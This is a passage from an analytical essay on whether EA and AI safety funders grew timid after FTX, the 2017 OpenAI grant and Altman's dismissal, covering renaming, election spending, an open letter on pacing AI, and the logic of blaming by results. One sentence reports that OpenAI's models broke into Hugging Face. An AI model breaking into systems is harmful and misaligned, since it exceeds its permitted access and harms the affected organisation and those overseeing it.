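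Six of the eight also agreed that much EA outreach understated how much worry about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Eight insiders are a tiny sample, and the question combined two claims, so anyone who thought the understatement was harmless had no clear way to answer. Nobody asked why outreach understated this. The survey also concerned outreach under EA's own name, which might attract a student with talk of malaria nets when the organisers mostly hoped she would work on AI. An old reason for doing this was that extinction from AI sounded too strange to open with. The group's main remedy was to recruit openly for specific causes, which would make the field talk about AI more.

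By 2025, critics were complaining about AI safety groups that hid their roots in EA. *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025) gave an example, which it acknowledged was fictionalised, of a local EA group that had taken a neutral name but kept the same causes. Only three or four of about 25 people at the group's retreat were vegetarian or vegan, where the writer would once have expected about 70%. The paper's other example, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, is easier to check. The simplest summary of AI risks in BlueDot's curriculum covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before any danger the writer thought serious. The writer had also met people who finished the course apparently unaware that anyone worried about extinction.

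According to the writer, AI safety organisations were moderating their message to attract talented staff, political allies and conventional respect, and it was working. The writer mentioned FTX once, as a possible reason for wanting to cut ties with the past. If this account is right, the organisations chose the approach they thought best for the mission, so the choice was not defensive even if it was a mistake. The writer feared that an organisation that plays down its purpose for long enough will fill up with people who never shared it. In the discussion, one reader pointed out that many charity leaders worry about having to fire staff and so adapt their message to potential funders, which is also fear, but of running out of money rather than of being blamed.

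BlueDot does not seem to have become timid. By October 2025 it was offering a course on strategy for advanced AI that included readings on AI-enabled coups, which MacAskill was pleased to see. A course provider that mainly wanted to avoid controversy could have left those readings out.

### What did MacAskill mean by a "PR mentality"?

MacAskill most directly claimed that fear of publicity changed behaviour. He wrote that after FTX the core of EA adopted a "PR mentality", which he defined as asking what is good for EA's brand before asking which ideas are true and important. He didn't claim to know what people should have done in the first months, but he thought the habit had persisted. He thought it hadn't even improved the brand, and that its main effects were that online discussion declined and more people came to see EA as a movement of the past.

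MacAskill's account is good evidence about the mood of the movement's leaders, whom he knows well. It is weaker evidence about grants, because he named no project that anyone had turned down and no AI safety group that had changed its plans. He was also writing about people who protect a movement's reputation. Those who do so to keep EA able to recruit and raise money are trying to prevent bad publicity from harming its mission. They may misjudge that harm, as MacAskill believes, without thinking about their own careers.

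He argued for more boldness on the grounds that EA will be controversial whatever it does, so further controversy does less harm. He pointed to FTX, left-wing hostility to billionaires, right-wing hostility to a California AI bill, and the technology industry's anger over Altman's dismissal. This is plausible for hostile articles, since the tenth does less damage than the first, but less convincing for relationships. An official who still takes calls from a mildly controversial group might stop after one more scandal, so a group with few such contacts left should be careful with them.

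MacAskill also had the impression that EA's communications staff wanted to play down the movement's focus on AI. If he and the Substack writer are both right, AI safety groups were playing down their ties to EA at the same time.

Legal advice explains some of the quiet after FTX. Effective Ventures said little about FTX in 2023, when the bankruptcy estate could still sue over past grants and Britain's charity regulator was investigating. A lawyer will usually tell a client in that position to say nothing, however well the client behaved. Such silence protects the charity's money as well as the people who run it, so outsiders can't infer much about motives from it.

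### Was the new name an attempt to escape the past?

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that many outsiders still equated it with Good Ventures, although it now worked with many donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI. Several public embarrassments had also given it an obvious motive to change its name, though its staff did not give that as a reason.

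Coefficient Giving's explanation for its new name did not mention FTX or the 2017 grant to OpenAI. This tells us little, because an organisation is unlikely to list a scandal among its public reasons for a name change. The organisation's actions are better evidence. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that by November 2025. It had set up a ten-person team to work with them and was turning its programmes into funds that any large donor could join. An organisation seeking other large donors has a practical reason not to look as if it serves only one couple. In the same announcement, Berger claimed credit for funding AI safety since 2015 and said he expected the partnership with Good Ventures to grow, which would be odd things to emphasise if he were trying to distance the organisation from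 its past.

The staff also felt that the word "Open" no longer fitted. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote about the possible drawbacks of people it was hiring. The communications director said this did not work well as the organisation grew.

Publishing less also gives critics less to quote. Critics of the OpenAI grant, for example, could quote Open Philanthropy's disclosures about Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's researchers. But Open Philanthropy announced in 2016, before all three episodes, that it would use the word "transparency" less. Fear of blame could not have started that policy, though it may have discouraged staff from reversing it.

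### Have other donors picked up the risky work?

Good Ventures gives the most, but AI safety groups can also apply elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, often to individuals. Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are the other large institutional donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and its grants helped keep Oliver Habryka's Lightcone going after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

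In areas where Coefficient Giving thinks a wider range of funders is especially important, it prepares lists of possible grants to suit particular donors. A project can therefore drop out of the largest funder's accounts and continue with another donor's money, as some right-of-centre AI policy work may have done.

The growth in outside money is poor evidence that unusual AI projects have found other funders. Two of the largest pools, $125 million to reduce lead poisoning and $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress, have nothing to do with AI safety. Their goals are also easy to explain, which probably helped attract donors.

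A bigger change may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In 2025 MacAskill expected hundreds of them to have large sums to give away, totalling billions of dollars. Unlike a foundation's programme officer, someone giving away her own money has no employer to disappoint, and strangers may forgive her more readily, as they did the heart patient who decided for himself. But many of these donors will owe their fortunes to Anthropic, and they may be less willing to fund projects that are risky because they criticise the company.

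### How much did safety-minded donors spend on elections?

In 2022, a political committee that Sam Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost, and the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made the effort look worse within months. Donors who feared a repeat of this embarrassment would have stayed out of congressional primaries.

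AI safety advocates spent more on elections instead of becoming quieter. Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stricter AI rules, spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Manhattan primary in June 2026, which he lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million opposing two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

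The clearest retreat under criticism came from the other side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after OpenAI employees objected to the group's campaign against Bores. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. Leading the Future did so partly because it thought money went further in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

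Some of Public First's money came from outside the AI safety movement. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action. The company wrote that it did not want "to sit on the sidelines" while others made policy, according to Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic sells AI and competes with OpenAI, so its gifts may also serve its business.

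Anthropic's gifts were also more cautious than they first appeared. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that the company had forbidden the use of its first gift for campaign advertisements. Newspapers had assumed the money would pay for them, and Public First had not corrected the mistake, which made the group look stronger than it was. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reported that the same restriction applied to the second gift.

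The $63 million is hard to reconcile with Public First Action's fundraising. The non-profit had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. If Anthropic's half could not go to candidates, only about $40 million could. Either other donors gave over $20 million more, in the last weeks or directly to the network's super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates), or the $63 million includes general advertising about AI. In either case, donors other than Anthropic contributed large sums to the campaigns.

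Some of those people preferred to stay anonymous. Super PACs must name their donors, but a non-profit like Public First Action need not, so donors can give to the non-profit and have it pass the money on. At least $5.5 million had gone this way by April, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Only six individuals had given to the super PACs under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

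Anonymous donors gave despite not wanting to be named. They may fear blame if a candidate loses or turns out to be a crook, think that an opponent would use their name against the candidate, or simply dislike being asked for money.

Others gave directly to candidates, whose campaigns have to report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Anthropic employees had given over $880,000 this way by the end of March 2026, an average of more than $12,500 each. That works out at about 70 people, any of whom a reporter could look up. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that their chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC under his own name.

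### Have people stopped calling for a slowdown?

Some campaigners became louder soon after FTX failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a book arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's methods, everyone will die.

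A larger group spoke up in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people eventually signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

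Signing the letter took less courage than its subject suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and a signatory could go unnoticed among a thousand colleagues. Most signatories built AI for a living, so the letter is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than of how willing safety charities are to speak out, though two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it.

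The organisers worded the request carefully, asking for the ability to slow down later without using the word "pause" or spelling out the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that these choices let people with different views sign, and he supported the letter although he would have been more explicit. The signatories' own comments support this. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

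In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The 2026 letter was quieter about the danger but, unlike the earlier statement, it called for a specific policy. A lobbyist who drops a frightening word to gain a thousand signatures is bargaining rather than avoiding blame, since nobody would have blamed her for keeping the word if the letter had failed.

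### How could anyone tell caution from growth?

A foundation that moves from funding eccentric individuals to funding established institutes may be afraid of blame. The field may also have matured, with more experienced staff and more officials willing to listen, so that conventional work now does more good. Or the foundation may have left the eccentrics to donors who suit them better. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

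| Explanation | Money for risky work, all funders together | When it changes | What people privately thought of the work they dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Falls | Soon after a scandal | It was better than what replaced it |
| Professional growth | Holds up, but becomes a smaller share | As the field gains staff and allies | Conventional work now does more good |
| Division of labour | Holds up, but comes from other donors | When one funder withdraws | Someone else should pay for it |

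Judging whether a field has become more cautious requires looking at both the share and the total amount of its spending that goes to risky projects. Suppose a field spends $100 million in one year, including $40 million on risky projects, and five years later spends $400 million, including $80 million on risky projects. The risky share has halved, from 40% to 20%, while the money for risky projects has doubled. People could cite the same spending as evidence that the field has become either more or less cautious.

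To find out whether funders became more cautious, someone would have to list every large funder's grants from about 2019 onwards and sort them by type. Signs of a riskier grant include a recipient that is a new organisation, an individual, a political campaign, or a group that no other large funder supported. Changes in failure rates would also be evidence. If 70% of a hits-based funder's projects used to fail and now 30% do, the funder has probably started choosing safer projects, unless it has become much better at picking them.

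No one appears to have published data tracking how risky AI safety projects have been over time. Existing tallies mostly add up AI safety money by funder or subject, which doesn't show how risky the projects were. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, came closer by estimating that American AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. But a single estimate cannot show a change over time, and he didn't attribute the ratio to fear. He thought that grantmakers with research backgrounds felt more comfortable funding research, and that they had no written scoring system to correct for this.

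Outsiders may now find it harder to assess Open Philanthropy's past grants. When it became Coefficient Giving, it replaced its central grants database with a separate list of featured grants for each fund. These lists are unsuitable for this because the staff who choose the grants may leave out the failures.

The best data are the forecasts Open Philanthropy's staff have long recorded when recommending grants, such as a 30% chance that a project reaches its goal within two years. If the average forecast rose sharply after November 2022, staff were choosing projects they thought less likely to fail, and their notes from the time might explain why. Coefficient Giving could check this in its own files without waiting for the projects to succeed or fail.

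## What do the three episodes teach once luck is set aside?

If funders have become more cautious since 2022, they may have been right to. Careless people have more disasters than careful ones, so a disaster can be fair evidence of carelessness, although it is a mistake to judge a decision only by its result. How strong the evidence is depends on how often careful people have disasters too.

### When is a bad result fair evidence against the person who decided?

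Suppose that 200 of 1,000 funders are careless and 800 are careful. Over ten years, each careless funder has a 10% chance of a scandal and each careful one has a 2% chance. On average, 20 careless funders and 16 careful ones will have a scandal. An outsider who knows only that a certain funder had a scandal should raise the probability that it was careless from 20% to 56% (20 in 36). This isn't outcome bias, because the outsider has no other information.

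Now suppose that careful funders also face a 10% chance of scandal, because they back risky projects whose benefits justify the danger. On average, 20 careless funders and 80 careful ones will have a scandal, so the chance that a funder with a scandal was careless is still 20%. A hits-based funder could easily have scandals as often as a careless one, even though it checks its projects and takes good risks.

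A scandal is a good reason to read a funder's files, but an outsider who can read them should rely on them more than on the scandal. Suppose that 80% of careless funders and 10% of careful ones keep no proper record of checking their grantees. In the version where careful funders rarely have scandals, the chance that a funder was careless, given a scandal, is 56%. Finding proper records should lower that to about 22%, and finding none should raise it to about 91%.

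A long run without scandal is very weak evidence that a funder is careful. In the first version, 964 of the 1,000 funders have no scandal, and 180 of those are careless. That is 19%, barely below the outsider's initial estimate of 20%.

The praise FTX received while it was doing well was as outcome-biased as some of the blame that followed its collapse. At an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2022, someone had made stickers reading "What Would SBF Do?" Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote in early 2023 that he had taken financial success as a sign of competence, and that FTX had moved him a little towards a fast, chaotic style of running organisations. He dropped that view after the collapse, and said he had probably been wrong to base it on one company in the first place.

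### Is blaming people by results ever a good policy?

During the EA Forum's debate over TIME's article on FTX, one participant defended blaming people based on results. They argued that society admires risk-takers who succeed, so people would take too many risks if society also excused those who failed whenever their odds had looked good. Ideally, everyone would get praise or blame according to the expected value of their decisions, but that would require listing each person's decisions and estimating the odds for each. Judging by results takes much less work and still gives people some reason to choose well. The participant accepted that some people would get blame they did not deserve.

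Suppose a sound project succeeds 60% of the time and a reckless one 20% of the time. A backer gains 10 units from praise after a success and loses 10 from blame after a failure. On average, backing a sound project gains 2 units and backing a reckless one loses 6. Praise and blame therefore favour the sound project, even though nobody had to estimate any odds.

This only works if the backer gets the praise as well as the blame. If successes bring no praise, the sound project leaves its backer 4 units worse off on average, and the reckless one 8. The backer would still prefer the sound project, but would do best to back nothing. The participant's argument therefore applies much better to a celebrated founder like Bankman-Fried than to a programme officer at a foundation, who gets little credit when a grantee does well.

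The saving in effort also matters less for these three episodes than for everyday mistakes, because there were only three, they involved large sums, and many people wrote about them at length. Someone who wants to know what the decision-makers could have known has plenty to read.

### Should one event change anyone's mind?

Scott Alexander (2024), a blogger in the effective altruism movement, argued in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* that people usually learn far too much from a single disaster. His first example was whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone finds two theories equally likely, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic caused by a lab leak and the other giving 10%, so their overall estimate is about 21%. Learning that COVID-19 was a lab leak would make the first theory about three times as likely as the second and raise the estimate to 27.5%.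 Learning that it was not would lower the estimate to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so Alexander thought the answer mattered much less than people supposed.

He then applied this to his own movement and said he was being defensive about it. He listed four lessons people drew from FTX and found that the OpenAI board's failure suggested the opposite of each.

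| Subject | Lesson drawn from FTX | Lesson drawn from the OpenAI board |
|---|---|---|
| A star chief executive who seems dishonest | Speak out early, even without proof | Don't accuse anyone without proof |
| Boards | Companies need strong ones | Strong ones are dangerous and should be very careful |
| Publicity in a crisis | Stay silent until a good lawyer says otherwise | Tell your side at once |
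| Ethics and tactics | Do what is plainly right instead of calculating | Play corporate politics well or lose |

Alexander did not deny that the movement had blundered both times. He thought the right amount of suspicion lies somewhere in between, and that people find it by studying many cases. Anyone who changes course completely after each failure will keep swinging from one mistake to its opposite. His rule was that a single event, however big, should not change anyone's mind much.

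In the EA Forum discussion of *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, one reader agreed with the general point but called the list "an annoying strawman" of what critics had said. Another doubted that a happy medium was the right conclusion, because controlling the risks of AI requires different communication from controlling those of a digital currency. A third thought the movement had overreacted to FTX and recalled, without being sure, that its growth had soon recovered. The newsletter and pledge figures for 2023 contradict that recollection.

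The reader who complained of a strawman had a point, because several of the pairs stop being opposites once the advice is more precise. FTX had no real board, and OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but lacked the staff's support. Nobody at either company could restrain the chief executive for long, so both episodes support the same advice, to find out whether anyone can stop the person in charge. The advice about publicity also depends on the speaker's position. Bankman-Fried was facing prosecution, and anything he said could be used in court. OpenAI's directors had made a lawful decision that would fail unless employees and investors accepted it.

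The lab-leak arithmetic gives a small change because the two theories imply fairly similar chances of a leak. If the chances had been 33% and 1%, the estimate would have started at 17% and risen to 32% after one leak. One of Alexander's readers asked what his estimate of billion-dollar frauds connected with effective altruism had been before FTX. Alexander had shown his arithmetic for lab leaks but not for FTX, the event he felt defensive about. He could point to over a hundred mass shootings when he argued that one more should change nobody's mind, but effective altruism had only ever had a few billionaire donors, so one fraudster among them should count for more.

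Alexander's rule also fails when one event shows how something works. Another reader imagined a shop whose stock counts show about $200 of theft a day. One day the owner finds that a thief has taken $500 of goods without the count detecting it. After this one theft, the owner has to doubt every earlier count. Alexander allowed for such cases by listing exceptions for events that expose a deeper flaw in someone's model or teach people how the world works, such as a spouse cheating at the first opportunity.

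The OpenAI affair belongs among these exceptions. When more than 700 employees threatened to leave, directors learned that the board could not dismiss Altman against the employees' wishes. That had been true for some time before the vote and did not depend on luck that weekend. Bankman-Fried's crimes are closer to one more case of a known danger, that large donors sometimes commit fraud.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a broader version of Alexander's case in *Against Recent Events*, arguing that the whole of history is much better evidence than any recent event. But he also remarked that most people who play down recent events do so because they dislike what those events seem to show. So a movement that applies Alexander's rule to its scandals should also apply it to its successes.

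### Would the advice have been good if the episode had ended well?

One way to separate lessons from luck is to imagine that the episode ended well and ask whether its lesson would still have been good advice. If cryptocurrency prices had soared in late 2022, FTX's customers had left their money where it was, and the company had survived, Bankman-Fried would still have misused their deposits. Asking who oversaw his company would have been just as wise, though hardly anyone would have thought to recommend it.

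Critics can always convince themselves afterwards that a reason was obvious, so it helps to look for people who gave the advice beforehand. Early in 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds that year at 1%. Anyone who says the fraud was obvious has to explain why these forecasters missed it.

Some changes after a disaster don't need to pass this test, because the disaster altered the circumstances. Open Philanthropy had less money to give after FTX failed, so it raised its bar for grants. Todd reported its estimate that about 45% of its recent longtermist grants would not meet the new bar. A funder could refuse such grants in 2023 without believing it had been wrong to make them in 2021. Alexander similarly argued that a government should send aid to New Orleans after a hurricane, even if it has no reason to change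 its estimate of how often hurricanes come.

**Depending on one or two donors** was unwise whatever happened to FTX. Todd thought it had already been obvious that the company might lose 90% of its value in a cryptocurrency crash, even without fraud. Bankman-Fried had also said publicly that someone as rich as him should be indifferent between keeping his fortune and a fifty-fifty bet to double it or lose everything. In *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, a journalist recalls thinking this was an off-the-record scoop and feeling nervous for people who were making plans based on Bankman-Fried's grants.

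He was right to be nervous. Someone who takes such a bet ten times in a row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with 1,024 times the money, and otherwise ends up with nothing. The average result is the same as not betting. But a charity that has been promised $1 million will probably not get a thousand times as much if the donor wins, and it gets nothing if he loses.

A second donor helps a charity even if neither donor is reckless. If each donor has a 5% chance of stopping in a given year, a charity with one donor has a 5% chance of losing all its income. If two donors each give half and their troubles are unrelated, the chance of losing everything is 0.25%, and the chance of losing half is 9.5%. In 2022 the troubles were not entirely unrelated, because Meta's shares fell in the same year that FTX collapsed. Good Ventures' exits in 2024 involved no scandal but still hurt the charities that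 relied on it.

This lesson calls for more caution in how charities budget. They can keep reserves and avoid hiring on the basis of money that a donor has promised but not paid. It doesn't call for more caution in choosing donors, since a charity that responds to FTX by accepting money only from one respectable foundation becomes more dependent on a single donor. Finding more donors isn't easy either. Todd estimated that replacing one billionaire would take about 5,000 Google engineers, each giving 30% of their income, and the whole movement had fewer people than that. He had favoured a wider range of donors before FTX collapsed, and thought the collapse added little to the case for it.

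One participant in a forum discussion just after the collapse argued that charities should accept money from almost anyone, but should not give donors status in the movement in return. This would have limited the embarrassment over Bankman-Fried, but not the losses, since the bankruptcy estate could still reclaim grants from charities that had never praised him. Another participant proposed asking billionaires to move the money into a separate body before anyone made plans to spend it. That would protect grantees from a donor's bad luck or change of mind, but might not protect them from a fraudster's creditors, who could try to recover the money from the separate body too.

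### How far should people trust insiders?

Todd's most general change of mind was that he now thought it safer not to treat people in the movement as more trustworthy than average. He still believed the typical member was probably more trustworthy, but thought the movement also attracted a minority who were reckless, deceptive or willing to break norms. He also thought members were no better than anyone else at spotting these people. He recommended acting as if more than 1% of people were dangerous in this way.

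Todd's figure is a guess, but even a 1% risk per person matters in a large group. If a movement has 100 people in influential positions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63%. Its leaders could have calculated this before FTX existed.

James Fodor, a long-standing member of the movement, had made a similar argument within weeks of the collapse. In *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, Fodor (2022) denied that FTX was a one-off and listed earlier failures at organisations in or near the movement. They included a 2009 theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which he blamed on weak financial oversight; poor record-keeping and rapid changes of executive at the Centre for Effective Altruism between 2016 and 2019; and inadequate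 financial records at 80,000 Hours in 2018.

Fodor thought the common cause was that people in the movement found governance dull. They preferred to discuss philosophy and careers, and relied on friendship and shared values where other organisations would have rules. He wanted members to ask who answers to whom, whom a decision affects, who has a conflict of interest, how an organisation makes and records its decisions, and how a junior person can complain about a senior one. He didn't expect every local group to write elaborate policies, but thought these questions mattered more as an organisation gained money and power.

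He admitted that governance had improved at many of the older organisations and that he had no data on whether the movement was worse than others. The lack of data weakens his claim about the movement's culture, since any collection of young charities might produce a similar list over 13 years. It does little to weaken his advice, because a charity should want to prevent theft even if theft is just as common at other charities. Nobody needed to know what would happen to FTX to see that the thefts and missing records were a problem.

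However, better rules at the charities might not have exposed the fraud at FTX. Todd thought many of the proposed reforms would have made little difference. Most organisations in the movement already protected whistleblowers, as British and American law requires, and he doubted that better protection would have uncovered the fraud.

Ben West worked at Alameda for about three months in 2018 and disliked Bankman-Fried as a manager. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, he described warning signs that were weaker than TIME had implied. He noted, for example, that Bankman-Fried had let him tell prospective employees not to join and had paid him for shares that he had no written right to. West conceded that he could plausibly have predicted FTX's poor accounting from Alameda's. But he thought relying on people to notice signs was fragile, and he preferred checks that run whether or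 not anyone is suspicious.

Such a check has to go beyond audited accounts and the approval of professional investors, since FTX had both. According to a commenter under West's post, the auditors had not been hired to examine the company's internal controls. A charity could have asked whether an outside auditor had tested those controls and whether a board could dismiss the founder. FTX would have failed on both, and the charity would not have had to decide whether Bankman-Fried was a liar. Many honest young companies would fail too, but a charity could sensibly accept their gifts and wait for the money to arrive before spending any.

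This lesson calls for some caution and more openness. Todd wanted people to share small concerns about someone's character more readily, though he expected this to lead to more gossip. A rule that applies to every donor is also easier to act on than a suspicion about one, because the person asking questions isn't accusing anybody.

Todd also suggested that the movement should be less welcoming to people who proudly call themselves utilitarians, meaning those who think the right action is whichever produces the most wellbeing. He thought they were more likely to be reckless optimisers. This suggestion is harder to defend. One commenter supported it by supposing that 2% of the general population are psychopaths and that psychopaths are twice as likely as others to be utilitarians, which would make about 4% of utilitarians psychopaths. Even on those figures, a group that turned utilitarians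 away would exclude 24 non-psychopaths for every psychopath. Other commenters doubted that the evidence supported the figures. If FTX had ended well, few people would have thought the suggestion wise.

### What was the OpenAI board's power worth?

Todd wrote in early 2023 that he had become more sceptical of plans that rely on people in influential positions, such as those at AI labs, to make hard decisions at a crucial moment. He thought such plans depend too much on those people having good character. Months later, OpenAI's directors made such a decision when they dismissed Altman. They had the legal power to do so but could not make the dismissal last, a problem Todd had not mentioned.

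In a forum discussion that week, one commenter argued that Altman himself had given the safety-minded directors their power over him, so people were wrong to ask how those directors had let him take over OpenAI. The company was largely his creation. He had been one of its first two directors, had recruited for it, and had overseen the design of the structure that let the board dismiss him. Others doubted that he had known he was giving that power to people so worried about AI.

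Another commenter listed steps the directors could have taken earlier. They could have asked themselves why Altman had given them this power and whether his reasons would last. They could have sought stronger safeguards and consulted people who understood corporate politics. They could also have encouraged him to explain in public why he wanted a board that could overrule him, so that outsiders would understand if it ever did, and made it company policy that staff were free to criticise OpenAI. Altman would have found it harder to refuse these requests while he was still praising the board's independence.

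If the employees had accepted Altman's firing and he had left without a fight, admirers would have praised the directors' courage, but the directors' power would still have depended on the employees' consent. Boards would therefore still have had good reason to compare their legal rights with their real power. There would have been no support for the advice that boards should avoid upsetting anyone, because it rests only on the fact that this board lost. Anyone relying on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should ask whether staff and investors would accept a director they hated.

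This lesson calls for boldness early on. A director who wants to restrain a popular founder should ask for information, staff protections and independent advice while relations are good and the company is small. If she waits until she has lost all trust in him, her only choices may be to dismiss him or give in.

The directors also failed to explain their decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, or may have wanted to protect people who had confided in them. But they needed the staff to stay, so they had to give at least one reason the staff could assess. Preparing such an explanation would have been sensible even if nobody had asked for it.

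In November 2023 many people concluded that the directors had acted on a whim or out of ideology. After Toner's account and the law firm's review came out in 2024, it was much harder to say they had no reason, though people still dispute whether it was good enough. Alexander wrote in January 2024, before either disclosure, when the lesson about never accusing a chief executive without proof looked stronger than it does now.

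Applying this lesson therefore requires openness about the reasons for a decision, both when it is made and afterwards. In November 2023, one commenter complained that the insiders best able to say what had gone wrong had chosen not to talk or had promised not to. Outsiders who have to guess at the reasons for a decision will mostly judge it by its result.

### What did the 2017 grant fail to buy?

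Open Philanthropy's staff wanted a seat on OpenAI's board because they correctly expected the company to matter a great deal. People who now call the grant foolish because OpenAI became so powerful are citing the reason a seat was worth having.

The weak part was Open Philanthropy's ability to use the seat. One director can be outvoted, and a donor that has already promised three years of money has little left to threaten with. The commenter who stressed Altman's role in creating the board said Open Philanthropy had confirmed to him that it no longer controlled the seat after the first three years. He also thought Altman could have found the $30 million himself, in which case a threat to withdraw the grant would have had little force even in 2018.

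Open Philanthropy could have asked for more in 2017, such as a lasting right to appoint a director, or for the money to go to named safety projects, with each year's payment depending on the previous year's work. One forum commenter suggested making it an explicit, public condition of support that the movement's members could criticise OpenAI, and then criticising it often enough that people remembered. That would also have partly answered Hoffman's complaint at the time that the grant amounted to an endorsement.

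If OpenAI had remained a careful non-profit, these terms would have done Open Philanthropy little harm. OpenAI might have refused them and ended the deal, but then Open Philanthropy's staff would have learned how much influence was on offer. So the advice to get enforceable terms passes the test, but the advice never to fund an AI company doesn't if the only argument for it is that this company went on to start a race.

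The May 2024 disclosures about OpenAI's agreements with departing employees strengthened the case for written terms. Anyone judging the company by its public commitments in 2023 had not been hearing from the people best placed to say whether it kept them. A funder or evaluator with the right to publish can respond to a broken promise without the company's permission.

This lesson calls for bolder bargaining. METR and Apollo Research followed it when they insisted on being able to describe the limits on what they could publish. A group that avoids every AI company because of the 2017 grant draws too broad a lesson from it, though a group may have other reasons to stay away, such as thinking that safety work there mostly speeds up the technology.

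### Which lessons go too far?

*Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* (burner, 2022), an anonymous EA Forum post published three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, listed "Ambition was a mistake" and an end to earning to give among the wrong conclusions. Both are easy to test by supposing that FTX had prospered. People would then have cited Bankman-Fried as proof that ambition and earning to give work, but one man's career is poor evidence either way.

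Todd kept a narrower version. He became more sceptical of encouraging people to become billionaires for charity, partly because that gives one person so much influence, which would be a concern even if the billionaire were honest. He saw little reason to change his mind about software engineers who donate part of their salaries.

Todd also rejected the idea that the movement's attitude to risk caused the disaster. Bankman-Fried's views on risk were extreme even within the movement. The fraud was also a bad bet by his own standards, because it was likely to come out and do enormous harm, so its failure was not just bad luck. Todd still thought that people who make up only a small part of the cause they support can reasonably take risks, unless their project could set back the whole field.

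The Future Fund collapsed because FTX failed, not because its grants were risky. If it had funded only established universities, they would have lost their promised money too. The collapse is therefore a reason for foundations to check their donors and grantees more carefully, but it does not justify avoiding hits-based giving.

Organisations that stopped using the name "effective altruism" are a mixed case. Todd expected the name to be controversial for years, and advised groups that wanted broad appeal to distance themselves from it. This advice reasonably depends on how FTX ended, because the collapse made the name more of a liability. But the collapse justifies only as much distance as the damage requires, and polls since then have found little damage among the general public. It also gives no group a reason to hide its worries from recruits, which would have been bad advice even in 2021,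 when the name was still an asset.

Alexander thought dramatic events matter mainly because they help people coordinate. Everyone in Hollywood may have known that abuse was common, but only after the accusations against Harvey Weinstein could people who wanted to act against it count on each other's support. Similarly, someone at a foundation who had wanted conflict-of-interest rules for years would have found them much easier to get in December 2022 than in June. Bad rules would also have been easier to pass, so the best time to decide which rules are worth having is before the next scandal.

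## How can a funder learn from failures without becoming defensive?

Rules that make a funder more careful can easily make it more timid. If every failed grant leads to another form and another approval, staff will soon prefer grants that are unlikely to fail. A funder can learn from failures while still taking good risks by reviewing decisions without looking at their results, announcing in advance how many failures it expects, asking what caused a failure instead of whom to blame, sharing decisions with other donors, and publishing what it will not fund.

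### Should reviewers judge the decision or the result?

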